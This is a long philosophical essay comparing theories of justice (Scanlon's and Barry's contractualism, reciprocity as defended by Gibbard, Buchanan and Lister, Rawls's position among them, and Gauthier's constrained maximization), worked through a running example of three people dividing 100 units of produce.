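In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. The parties to this agreement know who they are. Scanlon wrote about rejection instead of acceptance because, as Jussi Suikkanen explains in the introductory chapter *Contractualism*, self-sacrificing people may accept principles that are very bad for them. Their acceptance should not make it right to treat them badly.

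To use the test, one first works out how people would live if everyone adopted each of the competing sets of principles. One then looks for the objections that people in different positions would have. They may object only on their own behalf, and only for what Scanlon calls *generic reasons*, which do not depend on personal tastes. Injury, poverty and lack of freedom provide such reasons. Finally, one compares the strongest objections to the competing principles, one person's against another's. A person can reasonably reject a principle if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally strong objection.

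If the producers take all 100 units, D will die and can object for that reason. If they meet D's needs, A and B can each object to losing 10 units. But both would still be better off than if they worked alone and would have more than D needs to live. D's objection is clearly stronger, so D can reasonably reject a principle that leaves D with nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasonable person withdraws her objection when she sees that someone else's is more pressing.

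The answer would be the same if a thousand producers each had to give up 10 units. Scanlon does not let people combine their objections. His example is an accident during a World Cup final. Jones is trapped in a transmitter room, suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt for fifteen minutes a broadcast that millions of people are enjoying. A classical utilitarian adds up the lost enjoyment and, if the audience is large enough, leaves Jones where he is. On Scanlon's view, nobody in the audience has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, so the broadcast has to stop.

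Refusing to add up objections is less attractive when the harms are closer in size. Suppose rescuers can save either one person from death or a million people from blindness. The one person has the strongest individual objection, so the test appears to require the rescuers to save her. Scanlon replied that death and blindness may belong to the same broad category of seriousness. If they do, each member of the larger group can complain that her presence makes no difference to the decision, and this breaks the tie in favour of the larger group. Suikkanen reports that philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

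They also disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. One example is a policy of forcing a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. In Suikkanen's illustration, each person has a 0.999 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 chance of a harm worth −1,000. The expected value is 98.9, so beforehand everyone may have reason to welcome the policy. Scanlon thought this was the wrong answer, and he considered the objections of those who end up as subjects. But Johann Frick (2015) described a case that supports judging policies beforehand. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg, while the second gives each child a 0.999 chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying. Most people would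 choose the second vaccine, even though the children who die will have the strongest objection.

The choice of viewpoint makes no difference to D, who is already known to be unable to produce, but it would matter a great deal to healthy workers deciding how much to pay for disability insurance. If they discount each burden by its probability, they reason much like Buchak's parties behind the veil, and much of the difference between Scanlon and Rawls disappears.

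Scanlon builds his moral premise into the motive of the parties, who each want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. A party who wants this gains nothing by threatening to leave, because a threat doesn't answer anybody's objection. Whether real people have this motive, and whether it is strong enough to make them act justly, are separate questions. Scanlon also requires the agreement to be unforced. De Jasay points out that this excludes more than coercion, since no party may have a bargaining position so weak that others can insist on better terms for themselves. He calls this a hidden norm of equality. It is a moral condition, but Scanlon is open about his concern with how people should treat one another.

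### Barry: the same test for institutions

Barry used Scanlon's test to judge social rules and institutions. Cross identifies two premises behind the theory besides the moral equality of human beings. The first is that inequalities in rights and resources must be justifiable to the people who get least. The second is the "separateness of persons", by which Barry meant that people who do badly under a policy are owed a better justification than that others do very well under it.

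Barry rejected the veil because he thought real agreement protects this separateness. Suppose an arrangement benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent. If everybody knows their own position and everybody has to agree, the 5 per cent can object. Behind a veil, no one knows whether she belongs to the 5 per cent. Nothing distinguishes the parties, so they have nothing to disagree about, and one person choosing under uncertainty would do just as well. Barry concluded that the veil defeats the purpose of having a contract. A defender of Rawls could answer that maximin protects the 5 per cent too, but that protection depends on a disputed attitude to risk, whereas Barry's contract lets them object for themselves.

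Barry had also criticised the self-interest of Rawls's parties in his 1973 book-length study of *A Theory of Justice*. As Weale explains, Barry thought Rawls was wrong to infer what is good for a society from what is good for each of its members taken separately. It may be better to be rich than poor in a poor society, but it doesn't follow that a rich society is better to live in, because general affluence brings noise and uses up resources. Parties who take no interest in one another will also overlook the quality of relations among citizens, which Barry thought relevant to justice. In Barry's own version, the people keep their own aims but share the motive of Scanlon's parties.

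From this starting point Barry argued for liberal institutions. People hold different "conceptions of the good", or views about what makes a life worthwhile, and he thought that no such view is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it. People could therefore reasonably reject a constitution that privileged a religion they did not belong to, or one that denied them sexual freedom. But Barry thought that only a small fraction of what a modern legislature does concerns questions "where justice is of the essence", and that citizens may decide the rest by arguing and voting from their own conceptions of the good.

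One of Barry's examples is a referendum on a dam that would wipe out a rare fish, the snail darter. A voter who cares about the fish may think the result is disastrous but not unjust, provided the procedure was fair. Barry treated abortion and road safety in much the same way. He thought the procedure should involve more than a correct count of votes, because he wanted a society in which the best argument wins. He also distinguished the impartiality of rules from impartiality in private life. Parents may favour their own children and people may choose their friends as they like, because anyone could reasonably reject rules that left no room for such choices.

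Barry's theory clearly gives D a claim to something, but how much is less clear. He held that justice governs the distribution of income and wealth, which suggests a share close to A's and B's. He also held that a modern society must provide social security, health care and education, but that justice allows considerable variation in their level and form. So justice determines the amount if D's 20 units are a share of income, but voters may have a good deal of say if the units are a social security payment.

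### Falling below the no-agreement baseline

An equal three-way split leaves A worse off than working alone, which justice as mutual advantage never permits. Kis, in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that if everyone has a veto, no rational individual will endorse a scheme that is worse for him than refusing to cooperate. Rawls's parties can't use a veto this way because none knows whether she is the one who could have had 40 units alone. Scanlon's and Barry's parties do know, and A may object to her loss, but it is weighed against other people's burdens and may not be the heaviest.

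Impartiality does not require A to lose in every case. Both the division that meets D's needs and the arrangement with moderate rewards leave A above 40. But if the only division that nobody could reasonably reject leaves A below 40, the impartial theorist will still recommend it.

De Jasay thinks Rawls contradicts himself here. Rawls insists on unanimous consent and says that citizens should not have to accept lower prospects for the sake of others, yet his difference principle leaves some people worse off than they would otherwise be. The apparent contradiction comes from using two baselines. As early as 1958, Rawls measured the gains from an inequality against what people would have without it, not against what they could get by leaving. When everyone receives 33⅓ units, A loses nothing compared with equal shares but loses 6⅔ units compared with what A can produce alone.

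The dispute is therefore over which baseline has moral weight. An impartial theorist can argue that guaranteeing A at least 40 units lets A's strength determine part of the result. A can reply that she is not threatening anyone and does not owe others what she could have produced without them. This reply is serious because it rests on a moral claim to her own labour, not on bargaining power. Appealing to the moral status of persons does not settle the dispute, since A has that status as well.

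### Is the contract redundant?

If the moral premise already excludes bargaining power, the agreement may seem unnecessary. D's death seems reason enough to condemn a rule that gives D nothing. Simon Blackburn and other critics see no point in adding that this harm makes it reasonable for D to reject the rule, and that the rule is wrong because D could reject it. Weale similarly objected that Barry's contract is an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle" because it never leads to a surprising conclusion.

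Another worry is that the test is circular. Suppose people may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts or because it is unfair. They then have to know what is wrong or unfair before they can apply the test, so it only repeats moral judgements they have already made.

Scanlon replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can use wrongness as an objection to a principle, because wrongness is not something that happens to an individual. D can object to starving, but not to the injustice of letting D starve. Not all objections have to concern welfare. If one principle distributes burdens by race and another distributes the same burdens at random, the victims bear equally heavy burdens under both, but the victims of the first can also object that it treats their race as a reason for burdening them. Each victim's complaint is about how the principle treats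 her. Under the contractualist test, whether the principle is wrong depends on how her complaint compares with other people's complaints about the alternatives.

The reply succeeds against the charge that the test adds nothing. A utilitarian also gives D's interests the same weight as anyone else's, and still lets D starve if enough producers would each lose a little. Equal moral standing is therefore compatible with either adding up people's burdens or comparing them one by one. Scanlon's test requires the second, although a critic may say that he designed it to do so. The reply works less well for the complaint about race, because recognising that race is the wrong kind of reason for imposing a burden takes a good deal of moral judgement before any comparison begins.

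Barry had less need to resist the objection, because the separateness of persons was already one of his premises and his contract could not have introduced it. Cross reports that Barry regarded the contract as a useful method for handling difficult material clearly, and did not think it produced conclusions that were otherwise out of reach. In *Contractual Justice*, Barry (1996) said that he held the "equivalence" version of the test, which Simon Caney had distinguished from a "justificatory" version. Judging by the names, he could then maintain that just rules are the same as rules that no one could reasonably reject, without claiming that they are just because no one could reasonably reject them.

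Andrew Williams, in Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), warned about limiting people to citing a principle's effects on their own interests when they object to it. This keeps the test of reasonable rejection from being redundant, but a principle could then pass while permitting wrongful acts that harm no particular person's interests. Williams thought that Barry sometimes risked making the test redundant instead. In defending majority rule, Barry appeared to call the procedure "intrinsically fair", when his theory required him to show that it was fair because nobody could reasonably reject it.

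### Is "reasonable" too indefinite?

Weighing D's life against 10 units of A's is easy, but comparing two divisions that both keep D alive is much harder. D loses 13⅓ units in a move from equal thirds to (50, 30, 20), and A loses 16⅔ in the reverse move. A's loss is larger, but D is the poorest under the unequal division. A can add that equal thirds leaves her with less than she could have produced alone, and D can answer that A was lucky in her talents. Each has a reason to object, and the meaning of "reasonable" does not determine whose is stronger.

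Several critics pressed this point against Barry. Kelly's *Introduction* (1996) presented a special issue of the journal *Utilitas* on *Justice as Impartiality*, most of which came from a symposium held in London that April. Kelly later edited a volume on the book, which included revised arguments by several of the same critics. In that volume, Richard Arneson argued that Barry's test amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules backed by the best moral reasons. Few people would disagree with that advice, but it doesn't tell them which rules to follow. Kelly thought that Barry's reliance on reasonable agreement led to similar difficulties.

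Horton (1996), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, shared many of Barry's political views but denied that the theory justified them. He complained that Barry gave no criteria for identifying reasonable objections and did not make clear how any substantive conclusion followed from the test. His example was laws on seat belts and crash helmets, which Barry thought justice neither requires nor forbids. Horton could not see why, since justice should require a helmet law if riding without a helmet does serious harm, and should forbid such a law if riding without one is a more or less harmless expression of someone's way of life. He suspected that Barry was relying on an unstated idea of people's real interests.

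Barry admitted that he used substantive moral ideas to decide what people could reasonably reject, and wrote that he was "not in the least embarrassed" by it. Horton asked in response why these ideas, unlike other moral ideas, should count as independent of any conception of the good. Barry answered the charge of vagueness by saying that the agreement is hypothetical and that its parties can succeed only if they share a standard of reasonableness, so the theory assigns them one. The reader cannot tell from this reply alone what the standard is.

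Cross offers a better defence. The parties want to reach agreement and accept that no conception of the good is certain enough to impose on others, so they give up arguments that rest on their own way of life. The remaining arguments are about how to treat people as equals, and these leave less room for disagreement. This is fairly convincing for religious freedom. Believers who want an established church can't expect others to accept the truth of their religion as a reason, while dissenters can object that they would have less freedom than their neighbours. But Cross's defence helps little with the 100 units, because A and D are not disagreeing about how to live and both can argue from equality.

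De Jasay argued that Barry's theory works only if "reasonable" is as definite as a temperature in degrees, but in ordinary language it is closer to "nice weather". He thought Barry's only solution was to give the word a special meaning, and that Barry did this in his writing on economic justice, so that anyone who is placed lower than someone else can reasonably reject the rules responsible. This meaning settles the division at equal thirds and removes the vagueness, but Barry then needs an argument for it, because A will certainly not grant that wanting to keep 50 units is unreasonable. De Jasay's reading is also too strict, since Barry allowed inequalities that people bring about by their own free choices.

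In *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality*, Keith Dowding also defends Barry against critics who say that ideas of what is reasonable vary between cultures and so can't support a universal theory. He argues that the structure of Barry's theory is universal even though its results are not. In some times and places the theory is compatible with social arrangements that would now seem illiberal, but today it entails liberal principles. This makes the vagueness less of a problem, because people in a particular society can draw on the reasons available to them. It also means that the theory achieves only part of what Barry promised, which Horton quotes as "a universally valid case in favour of liberal egalitarian principles".

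## Reciprocity as a third position, and where Rawls belongs

People often treat others well because those others have treated them well. In "Constructing Justice" (1991), an essay on Barry's *Theories of Justice*, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that Barry's choice between mutual advantage and impartiality leaves out this motive. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, describes the kind of person Gibbard had in mind as someone who pursues her own idea of a good life but treats well those who treat her well, as a matter of principle, not strategy. Gibbard found this third position, reciprocity, in Rawls.

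### Owing a fair return

Suppose B helps A bring in her harvest on the understanding that A will help with B's a week later. A then decides to leave the valley for good. She will never need B again, and nobody in her new home will hear how she behaved. If she cares only about her own comfort, mutual advantage gives her no reason to stay the extra week. If she values reciprocity, she does have a reason, because she owes B something for the help. A contractualist would also tell her to stay, because B could reasonably reject a principle that let people leave without returning help they had accepted on those terms. But the contractualist would apply the same test to A's treatment of people who have never done anything for her.

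Reciprocity resembles impartiality in what moves people, since it can lead A to act when she has nothing to gain. It is closer to mutual advantage in whom it covers. A owes B a return even if B is too weak to cause her trouble, but she doesn't obviously owe one to D, who has given her nothing.

Nielsen claims that fair reciprocity either is too indeterminate to be useful or reduces to mutual advantage, though he hardly argues for this. Reciprocity does not seem to reduce to mutual advantage, because it gives A a reason to stay and mutual advantage does not. The charge of indeterminacy is more plausible, because wanting to be fair does not determine how much A should give B. A fair return for B's part in producing the 100 units could be 40 units if the two split the surplus evenly, 33⅓ if shares follow what each can produce alone, or 50 if partners should simply share equally.

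### Contributors and subjects

A theory of reciprocity also has to settle who has a claim at all. The philosopher Allen Buchanan addressed this in a 1990 article, which Farrelly (2004) reprints in abridged form in *Contemporary Political Theory*. Buchanan's "justice as reciprocity" covers more than Gibbard's position. In its self-interested version, which he finds in Gauthier, people with nothing to contribute have nothing to bargain with. In its fair version, people who benefit from others' contributions owe something in return, but only to contributors. Both versions require contribution, so they make a person's rights depend on her power to affect other people.

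Buchanan contrasted both with *subject-centred* justice, which grounds a person's basic rights in features of that person, such as her needs, rather than in what she can do for or to anyone else. This is close to justice as impartiality, but it need not involve any agreement.

Buchanan objected to the view that people can acquire rights to resources only if they are able to contribute. He did not deny that contributing can create special claims. If five neighbours dig a well and a sixth stays at home, the five may have a better claim to the water, but the sixth could still have a right to drink if she is dying of thirst.

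Buchanan's most original argument is that whether someone can contribute depends on the scheme of cooperation. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written contracts, yet participate fully in a community of hunters and gatherers. Suppose that A and B produce 100 units by a method too complicated for D to learn. With a simpler method, they would produce 75 units without D and 90 with D's help, so D would contribute 15. A and B prefer the complicated method because it produces more, but choosing it makes D a non-contributor. Whether that choice is fair to D is a question of justice, and Buchanan argued that reciprocity cannot answer it, because reciprocity covers only what the contributors to a given scheme owe one another.

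A defender might reply that the requirement should cover potential contributors, including D, since there is a method under which D would contribute. But many people could contribute under some scheme, so the defender would have to say which schemes A and B ought to have considered. That requires a standard of fairness towards people with whom A and B do not yet cooperate.

Barry objected that reciprocity appeals to people who care about fairness, yet measures what they owe by what they have received. Lister quotes his complaint that, even with a fair baseline, returning like for like "allows for the exclusion of those who cannot provide benefits for others". If A stays for B's harvest because leaving would be unfair, she may well wonder whether it is fair that D starves for having been born unable to work.

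This does not show that reciprocity is inconsistent. A could care about returning what she owes and about nothing else that people call fair, just as some people are scrupulous only about money. But that motive seems too small a part of fairness to support a whole theory of justice.

### Where Rawls belongs

Rawls agreed with Gibbard's reading of his theory. According to *Advantage, mutual vs. reciprocal* (2024), a short account of Rawls's terms, he placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage. He also proposed a standard for a fair return. In passages of *Political Liberalism* (1993) quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls measures everyone's advantage from "a suitable benchmark of comparison", which for him is equality. He distinguishes this from measuring each person's gain from her situation "as things are",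 in a society where luck has already made property very unequal.

Suppose that A and B, without D, can choose among three schemes. The first gives them 36 units each. The second lets A earn more for extra effort and gives her 56 and B 44. The third taxes A less and gives her 70 and B 40. Both do better under the second scheme than under equal shares. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls added that those who are better off must not be better off to the detriment of those who are worse off. Moving from the second scheme to the third gives A 14 more units but leaves B with 4 fewer, so reciprocity favors the second scheme. This is the difference principle, which Rawls came to call "essentially a principle of reciprocity".

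When the total is fixed at 100, B gets 50 units under this standard, compared with 40 under Gauthier's bargain. Rawls's kind of reciprocity thus protects the weaker of two contributors from the stronger. This comparison does not yet cover D.

Barry thought Rawls's theory combined two traditions that do not fit together, and Kymlicka agreed. One is Hume's account of the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions in which people have a use for rules of justice: limited resources, limited generosity and conflicting aims. Rawls also included a rough equality of power, so that nobody can dominate the rest. The other tradition is Kant's idea that all persons have equal moral worth. The requirement of rough equality of power excludes D from justice, even though D has equal moral worth and would be included on Kant's view.

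Martha Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, similarly calls Rawls's theory a hybrid, because he adds Kantian moral elements to a contract made for mutual advantage between parties of roughly equal power and resources. She thinks mutual advantage still strongly influences who gets to be a party, despite the veil of ignorance. Her main example is relations between countries. In the figures she cites, income per head was $34,320 in the United States and $470 in Sierra Leone. A contract that each side enters for its own benefit gives the richer country little reason to share its wealth. Nussbaum would start instead from what every human being needs for a decent life, and would make fellowship a purpose of cooperation alongside advantage.

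Lister reports that the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman replies that this confuses the parties in the original position with the citizens who use it to think about justice. The parties pursue their own advantage, but citizens need not, and Rawls always meant mutual benefit relative to a fair baseline. As early as 1963, Rawls wrote that people owe justice to "those who are capable of a sense of justice", a group that includes many who can neither benefit nor threaten anyone. Freeman's reply is good on the question of motives, but Rawls's description of the circumstances of justice still includes rough equality of power.

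Wong (2017), in *Is Rawls Really a Kantian Contractarian?*, also calls Rawls a hybrid, but for a different reason. Scanlon and Barry judge practical reasoning by one standard, whether people could justify their conduct to others, while Rawls uses two. The *rational* concerns a person's pursuit of her own good, and the *reasonable* concerns terms that others can accept. Rawls called them "two distinct and independent basic ideas" and did not try to derive either from the other. On Wong's reading, he wanted to show that just institutions satisfy both, so that citizens have reason to support them both for their own good and from a sense of justice. Rawls still gave priority to the reasonable when the two conflict. Wong's point therefore bears more on why A should accept the rules than on what the rules give to D.

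Buchanan classed Rawls's theory as subject-centred. In Rawls's later work, people have claims because they are free and equal persons, whether or not they contribute, and Buchanan says that Rawls confirmed this in conversation. Buchanan admitted, however, that it was tempting to count Rawls as a theorist of fair reciprocity, because Rawls describes the problem of justice as dividing benefits among contributors.

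These readings concern different parts of the theory, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem. Reciprocity describes how Rawls's citizens treat one another and why they accept the difference principle. Their equal standing explains why the benchmark is an equal division rather than what each could get by bargaining, and on this point Rawls belongs with the impartial theorists. Hume's remaining influence is clearest in a working assumption about who the citizens are.

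### The assumption of full cooperation

Rawls designed his principles for a simplified society in which every citizen is "a normal and fully cooperating member of society over a complete life". Such a citizen has what he called the two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form a conception of the good. This assumption let him concentrate on how productive citizens should share what they make together, and postpone the question of what they owe to someone who will never be able to cooperate.

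It also postpones the question of special needs. Rawls judges how well off people are by their primary goods. If D received 33⅓ units and had to spend 15 of them on medical care, D would still count as being as well off as a healthy person with the same income. Farrelly notes in the introduction to his reader that this makes the theory less attractive to egalitarians who think society should compensate people for bad luck in their natural endowments.

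Rawls's defenders have suggested several ways to provide for D. Freeman would do so when citizens make laws, using Ronald Dworkin's test of how much insurance people would have bought against disability. Jonathan Quong concedes that the principles for "fully contributing members of society" cannot cover people too disabled to contribute, and relies instead on a natural duty to help those in distress. Since meeting that duty may take the joint effort of many people, he thinks the state can force everyone to do their part. In the example, the state could tax A and B 10 units each to keep D alive.

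Cynthia Stark proposed in 2007 that the parties should drop the assumption when they turn from basic principles to a constitution. Knowing that they might be unable to cooperate, they would choose a social minimum high enough to meet the basic needs of people like D. The difference principle would remain as contributors had chosen it. D could then rely on the 20 units needed to live but would not have an equal claim to the rest.

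In 2009, Christie Hartley revised the idea of cooperation itself by counting participation in relationships of mutual respect as a contribution to society. Many people who will never produce more than they consume can contribute in this way. D would then count as a cooperator from the beginning, unless D's disability ruled out such relationships too. This answers the charge of exclusion more directly than Stark's proposal does, but it extends the notion of contribution far beyond the units that A and B produce. A critic could fairly question whether D's claim to food depends on D's ability to take part in such relationships.

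Lister thinks Freeman's and Quong's responses have merit but will look ad hoc as long as the basic principles apply only to contributors. The responses would then rest on the conviction that disabled people have legitimate claims rather than on the theory. That seems right, and the same doubt applies to Stark's proposal, because her parties settle how to divide the gains before they learn that they may be unable to cooperate.

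### Unable and unwilling

Lister proposes asking why reciprocity matters and limiting it accordingly. Rawls wrote that "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others". Lister argues that this follows from the point of distributive justice, which he thinks is for people to recognise one another as equals, rather than being a regrettable fact about human nature. A person who shares fairly with someone who would never do the same may reduce inequality, but she can't create a relationship of mutual recognition by herself.

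This means the compliance problem no longer has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If A and B both want to share fairly, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and cheats only from fear of being exploited. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story like the one about Vanderschraaf's hunters. A and B still need laws and penalties, but mainly to agree on what counts as fair sharing and to reassure each other.

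Not all duties depend on such assurance. We may not torture a captured torturer for a small moral benefit, even though he would do the same in our place. Nor may we let a starving person die, when helping would take little sacrifice, because he would not have helped us. Lister thinks these duties hold regardless because they protect something whose importance does not depend on the relationship, such as a life, and because they concern a person's condition in itself, not how much she has compared with others. He accepts that some duties within relationships are also unconditional, such as those of parents to their children, but he thinks sharing the benefits of cooperation is different.

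Whether someone has failed to reciprocate then depends on why she gives nothing. A person who could contribute but refuses does not treat the others as equals, while a severely disabled person who produces nothing shows them no disrespect. Lister concludes that the disabled person has the same claim to the benefits of cooperation as anyone else.

D can therefore receive very different amounts under different versions of reciprocity. Under the contribution requirement, D gets nothing. Quong's duty of aid provides the 20 units that D needs to live. On Lister's view, D has an equal claim if D is unable to work but would share with A and B if their positions were reversed. With a fixed total and equality as the benchmark, that claim is worth 33⅓ units. If D could work and refuses, D loses the equal claim, but A and B must still prevent D from starving if doing so would burden them only slightly.

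Lister accepts that people owe no justice to a being who is wholly incapable of a sense of justice, with a possible exception for those who once had the capacity or will have it later. People would still owe such a being duties of humanity, such as not causing pointless suffering. Nussbaum objects that some people with severe mental disabilities cannot grasp principles but are capable of "complex forms of reciprocity". Lister allows that the threshold can be low, but he doesn't think everyone can meet it, and he fears that extending justice to those who can't would weaken what it demands among those who can. He thinks it is no coincidence that Nussbaum includes more people than Rawls but is prepared to settle for an "ample social minimum" instead of the difference principle.

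Distinguishing the unable from the unwilling is a real improvement, but to include the unable, the third position has to give up the idea of a return for benefits received. Gibbard's reciprocator owes B something because B has helped her. In Lister's theory, A owes D a share because D would have reciprocated if D could. A cannot check this, and she has received nothing from it. Her obligation now depends on D's standing as someone who could recognise her as an equal, which makes the theory much closer to a subject-centred one.

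### Keeping all three

In *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff questions whether we should choose only one of Barry's competing theories of justice, and argues for keeping all three of mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality. He also noticed how differently people can apply reciprocity. When he arrived in the United States in 1985, he heard a political journalist say in a lecture that the country had a new mood of "reciprocity". Wolff expected to hear about plans to give ordinary employees shares in their companies, which people were discussing in Britain at the time. The journalist meant making welfare recipients do community service. Both policies match benefits to burdens, but employee shares give more to people who already contribute, while community service demands a contribution from people who receive benefits.

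Buchanan's example of special claims suggests how the three positions might coexist. Reciprocity could govern what partners in a joint enterprise owe one another, while a subject-centred minimum protected everyone, including non-partners. Mutual advantage could help determine which acceptable schemes people will keep to. Many welfare states look something like this, combining pensions based on past contributions with basic support that does not depend on them.

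The arrangement works as long as the three positions do not support conflicting claims to the same goods. In the example they do, since A can claim 10 of her units as a fair return for her work and D can claim the same 10 to stay alive. A pluralist needs some way of ranking the two claims. If she ranks them by who has the stronger objection to going without, she has made the other two positions subordinate to impartiality.

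## Whether each theory's motive fits its standard

Wolff wanted to keep all three theories in play. Barry thought that mutual advantage and reciprocity both fail a test that any theory of justice has to pass. As Cross sets it out, the test in *Justice as Impartiality* consists of three questions:

- What is the motive for behaving justly?
- What makes a set of rules just?
- How are the answers to these two questions connected?

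Barry held that a theory of justice is inconsistent if its motive does not support its rules. He thought justice as reciprocity fails this test because a wish to be fair can't support rules that are mutually advantageous but unfair. His case against justice as mutual advantage starts from the compliance problem.

A mutual-advantage theorist answers the first two questions by pointing to the parties' own ends, so the answers seem to fit together well. But a person who accepted the rules to further her own ends can have the same reason to break them or to demand better ones.

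### Breaking the rules safely

Suppose A and B have agreed to share their 100 units 60 to 40. A harvests the last field alone and could hide 20 units, and B would blame the weather for the poor crop. A would end up with 80 units and B with 20, which is no more than B could produce alone. The agreement is still just by the standard of mutual advantage, since both do better when both keep it than they would with no agreement. But A is choosing between 60 units and 80, and if she cares only about how much she gets, she has a reason to cheat.

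Punishment deters cheating if it is likely enough. Suppose a cheat who is caught must return what she hid and pay a fine of 40 units, which would leave A with 20. A then gains on average from hiding the grain only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. The community could raise that chance by sending inspectors, but it would have to pay them, and they might take bribes. However good the inspection, some breaches will remain safe, and Barry's objection applies to those.

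In *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable*, Wolff asked whether Barry could settle the dispute between the theories in his favour on these grounds. According to Cross, Wolff answered that cheating threatens a society only if it is widespread and accumulates, which depends on contingent facts. This is a good reply if Barry's complaint is that a society based on mutual advantage would collapse, since shops survive some theft and most tax systems survive some evasion. But it doesn't give A a reason to keep the agreement when she can see that it will survive her cheating.

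### Demanding new terms

Barry's other argument is that the strong will try to upset terms that do not reflect their strength. It concerns open demands rather than secret breaches. Suppose A acquires a plough that she can work by herself, so she can produce more alone. B still produces 20 alone, and together they still produce 100. Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession, which divides the surplus evenly in this example, gives the following results.

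| A's product alone | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 55 | 25 | 67½ | 32½ |
| 70 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

When A can produce 70 units alone, she would rather leave than go on receiving 60. B would get only 20 if A left, so B has reason to accept 25. B works as hard as before and the two of them produce as much, but B receives 15 units less than under the old agreement, only because A now needs B less.

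In the middle case, A still does better with the old share of 60 than by leaving. But she can press for 67½ by pointing out that she would lose 5 units in a breakdown, while B would lose 20. A party can demand new terms whenever she has less to lose than before, even if she would still rather stay.

A mutual-advantage theorist can reply that the theory is still consistent, because justice depends on what the parties could get without an agreement, and 75 and 25 are therefore now the just shares. The motive and the standard have changed together, so the theory seems to pass Barry's test on this point. But the example does show that the agreement gives B little security, since B cannot plan on receiving 40 units for longer than A needs the help.

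The parties could try to prevent this by agreeing in advance never to reopen the terms. Both might welcome such a clause while neither knows who will become stronger. But once A has her plough, she would do better to break the clause than to keep it, so the theorist again has to explain why she should keep it.

On an impartial view, A's becoming better able to manage alone does not weaken B's objection to receiving less. A may have grounds for claiming more, such as having made the plough, but her readiness to leave is not one of them.

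### A disposition to keep agreements

Gauthier's defence in *Morals by Agreement* was that a rational person would change how she makes decisions. A *straightforward maximizer* asks on each occasion which act will bring her the most. A *constrained maximizer* keeps a fair agreement even when breaking it would bring her more, as long as she expects the others to keep it and expects to do better than if no one cooperated. Gauthier counted an agreement as fair if its terms come close to those of his rational bargain. The constrained maximizer doesn't restrain herself towards people who she expects will cheat, so they can't take advantage of her.

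This disposition benefits the person who has it because other people can partly detect it. Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Someone disposed to cheat will therefore lose some opportunities to cooperate.

Suppose that all of A's possible partners are constrained maximizers, who always recognise one another and sometimes recognise a cheat. If A is also a constrained maximizer, she gets 60 units. If she is a cheat, she gets 40 when a partner recognises her as one and refuses to work with her, and 80 when the partner does not. A cheat who is detected half the time gets 60 on average, so A does better by being trustworthy if partners detect more than half of all cheats.

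The threshold rises if there are many cheats. Suppose half of the possible partners are cheats, and A gets 30 units whenever one fools her. If she is as good at detecting cheats as everyone else, being trustworthy is now to her advantage only if people detect more than 60 per cent of cheats. The argument for being moral therefore depends on how honest other people already are and how well people can tell who is honest.

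Gauthier returned to this defence in "Mutual Advantage and Impartiality", his reply to Barry in Kelly's *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998). According to Cross, Gauthier argued that Barry had misunderstood how self-interest works among people who cooperate. They do best in the long run if others think them trustworthy, and by far the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. On this view, self-interest discourages the cheating that Barry expected it to encourage.

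This is convincing for people who work closely together for years. Every autumn, A would have to hide both the grain and any sign that she is the kind of person who hides grain. It is less convincing for a single sale to a stranger. It also offers little to a gifted liar, whose disposition other people can't read.

Another difficulty is that A could adopt a narrower disposition, to be honest except in the rare case where the gain is large and discovery is practically impossible. Since she would almost never act on the exception, she would look much like a person of complete integrity. Gauthier has to assume that people can't keep such an exception in reserve without it showing or spreading to other cases. That may be true of many people, but it is a claim about psychology, not rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have often questioned a similar assumption,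 that people who develop a disposition to cooperate lose the disposition to cheat.

Cross thinks it is an open question whether Gauthier or Barry is right about how much people would cheat, and finds it strange to decide a question about justice on that basis. If the answer depended on how many good liars a population has, mutual advantage could count as a theory of justice in one town but not in the next.

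Gauthier's disposition also fails to protect B once A has the plough. A constrained maximizer keeps an agreement only if it gives her more than she would have without cooperation, and the 60 units A gets under the agreement are fewer than the 70 she can now produce alone. She can insist on 75 while still refusing to steal from B.

### Hampton's dilemma and Moehler's charge

Jean Hampton's two explanations for conflict in Hobbes's state of nature, passion and reason, lead to a dilemma, because each also seems to explain why a contract to end the conflict won't work. If people fight because they are greedy and afraid, they will still be greedy and afraid after making the contract, so they will break it. If they fight because it is rational for each of them to distrust the others, it will also be rational for them to break the contract.

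Hobbes could answer that a sovereign makes it unsafe to break agreements. But a sovereign has power only as long as enough people obey orders and carry out punishments. If obedience is a burden that each person would rather leave to others, creating a sovereign raises the same problem the sovereign was supposed to solve. Hobbes's remedy may still work where a government already exists and people expect one another to obey it. It is harder to explain how they could have reached that point by agreement.

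Gauthier avoids the dilemma by having people change their disposition. They need a contract because they are straightforward maximizers, and they keep it because they have become constrained maximizers. This works only if a straightforward maximizer could make the change for her own reasons. Michael Moehler argued in 2020 that she could not, because constrained maximization moralizes practical reasoning and so goes beyond traditional contractarianism. Moehler does not object in general to basing morality on self-interest, and has developed a Hobbesian theory of his own.

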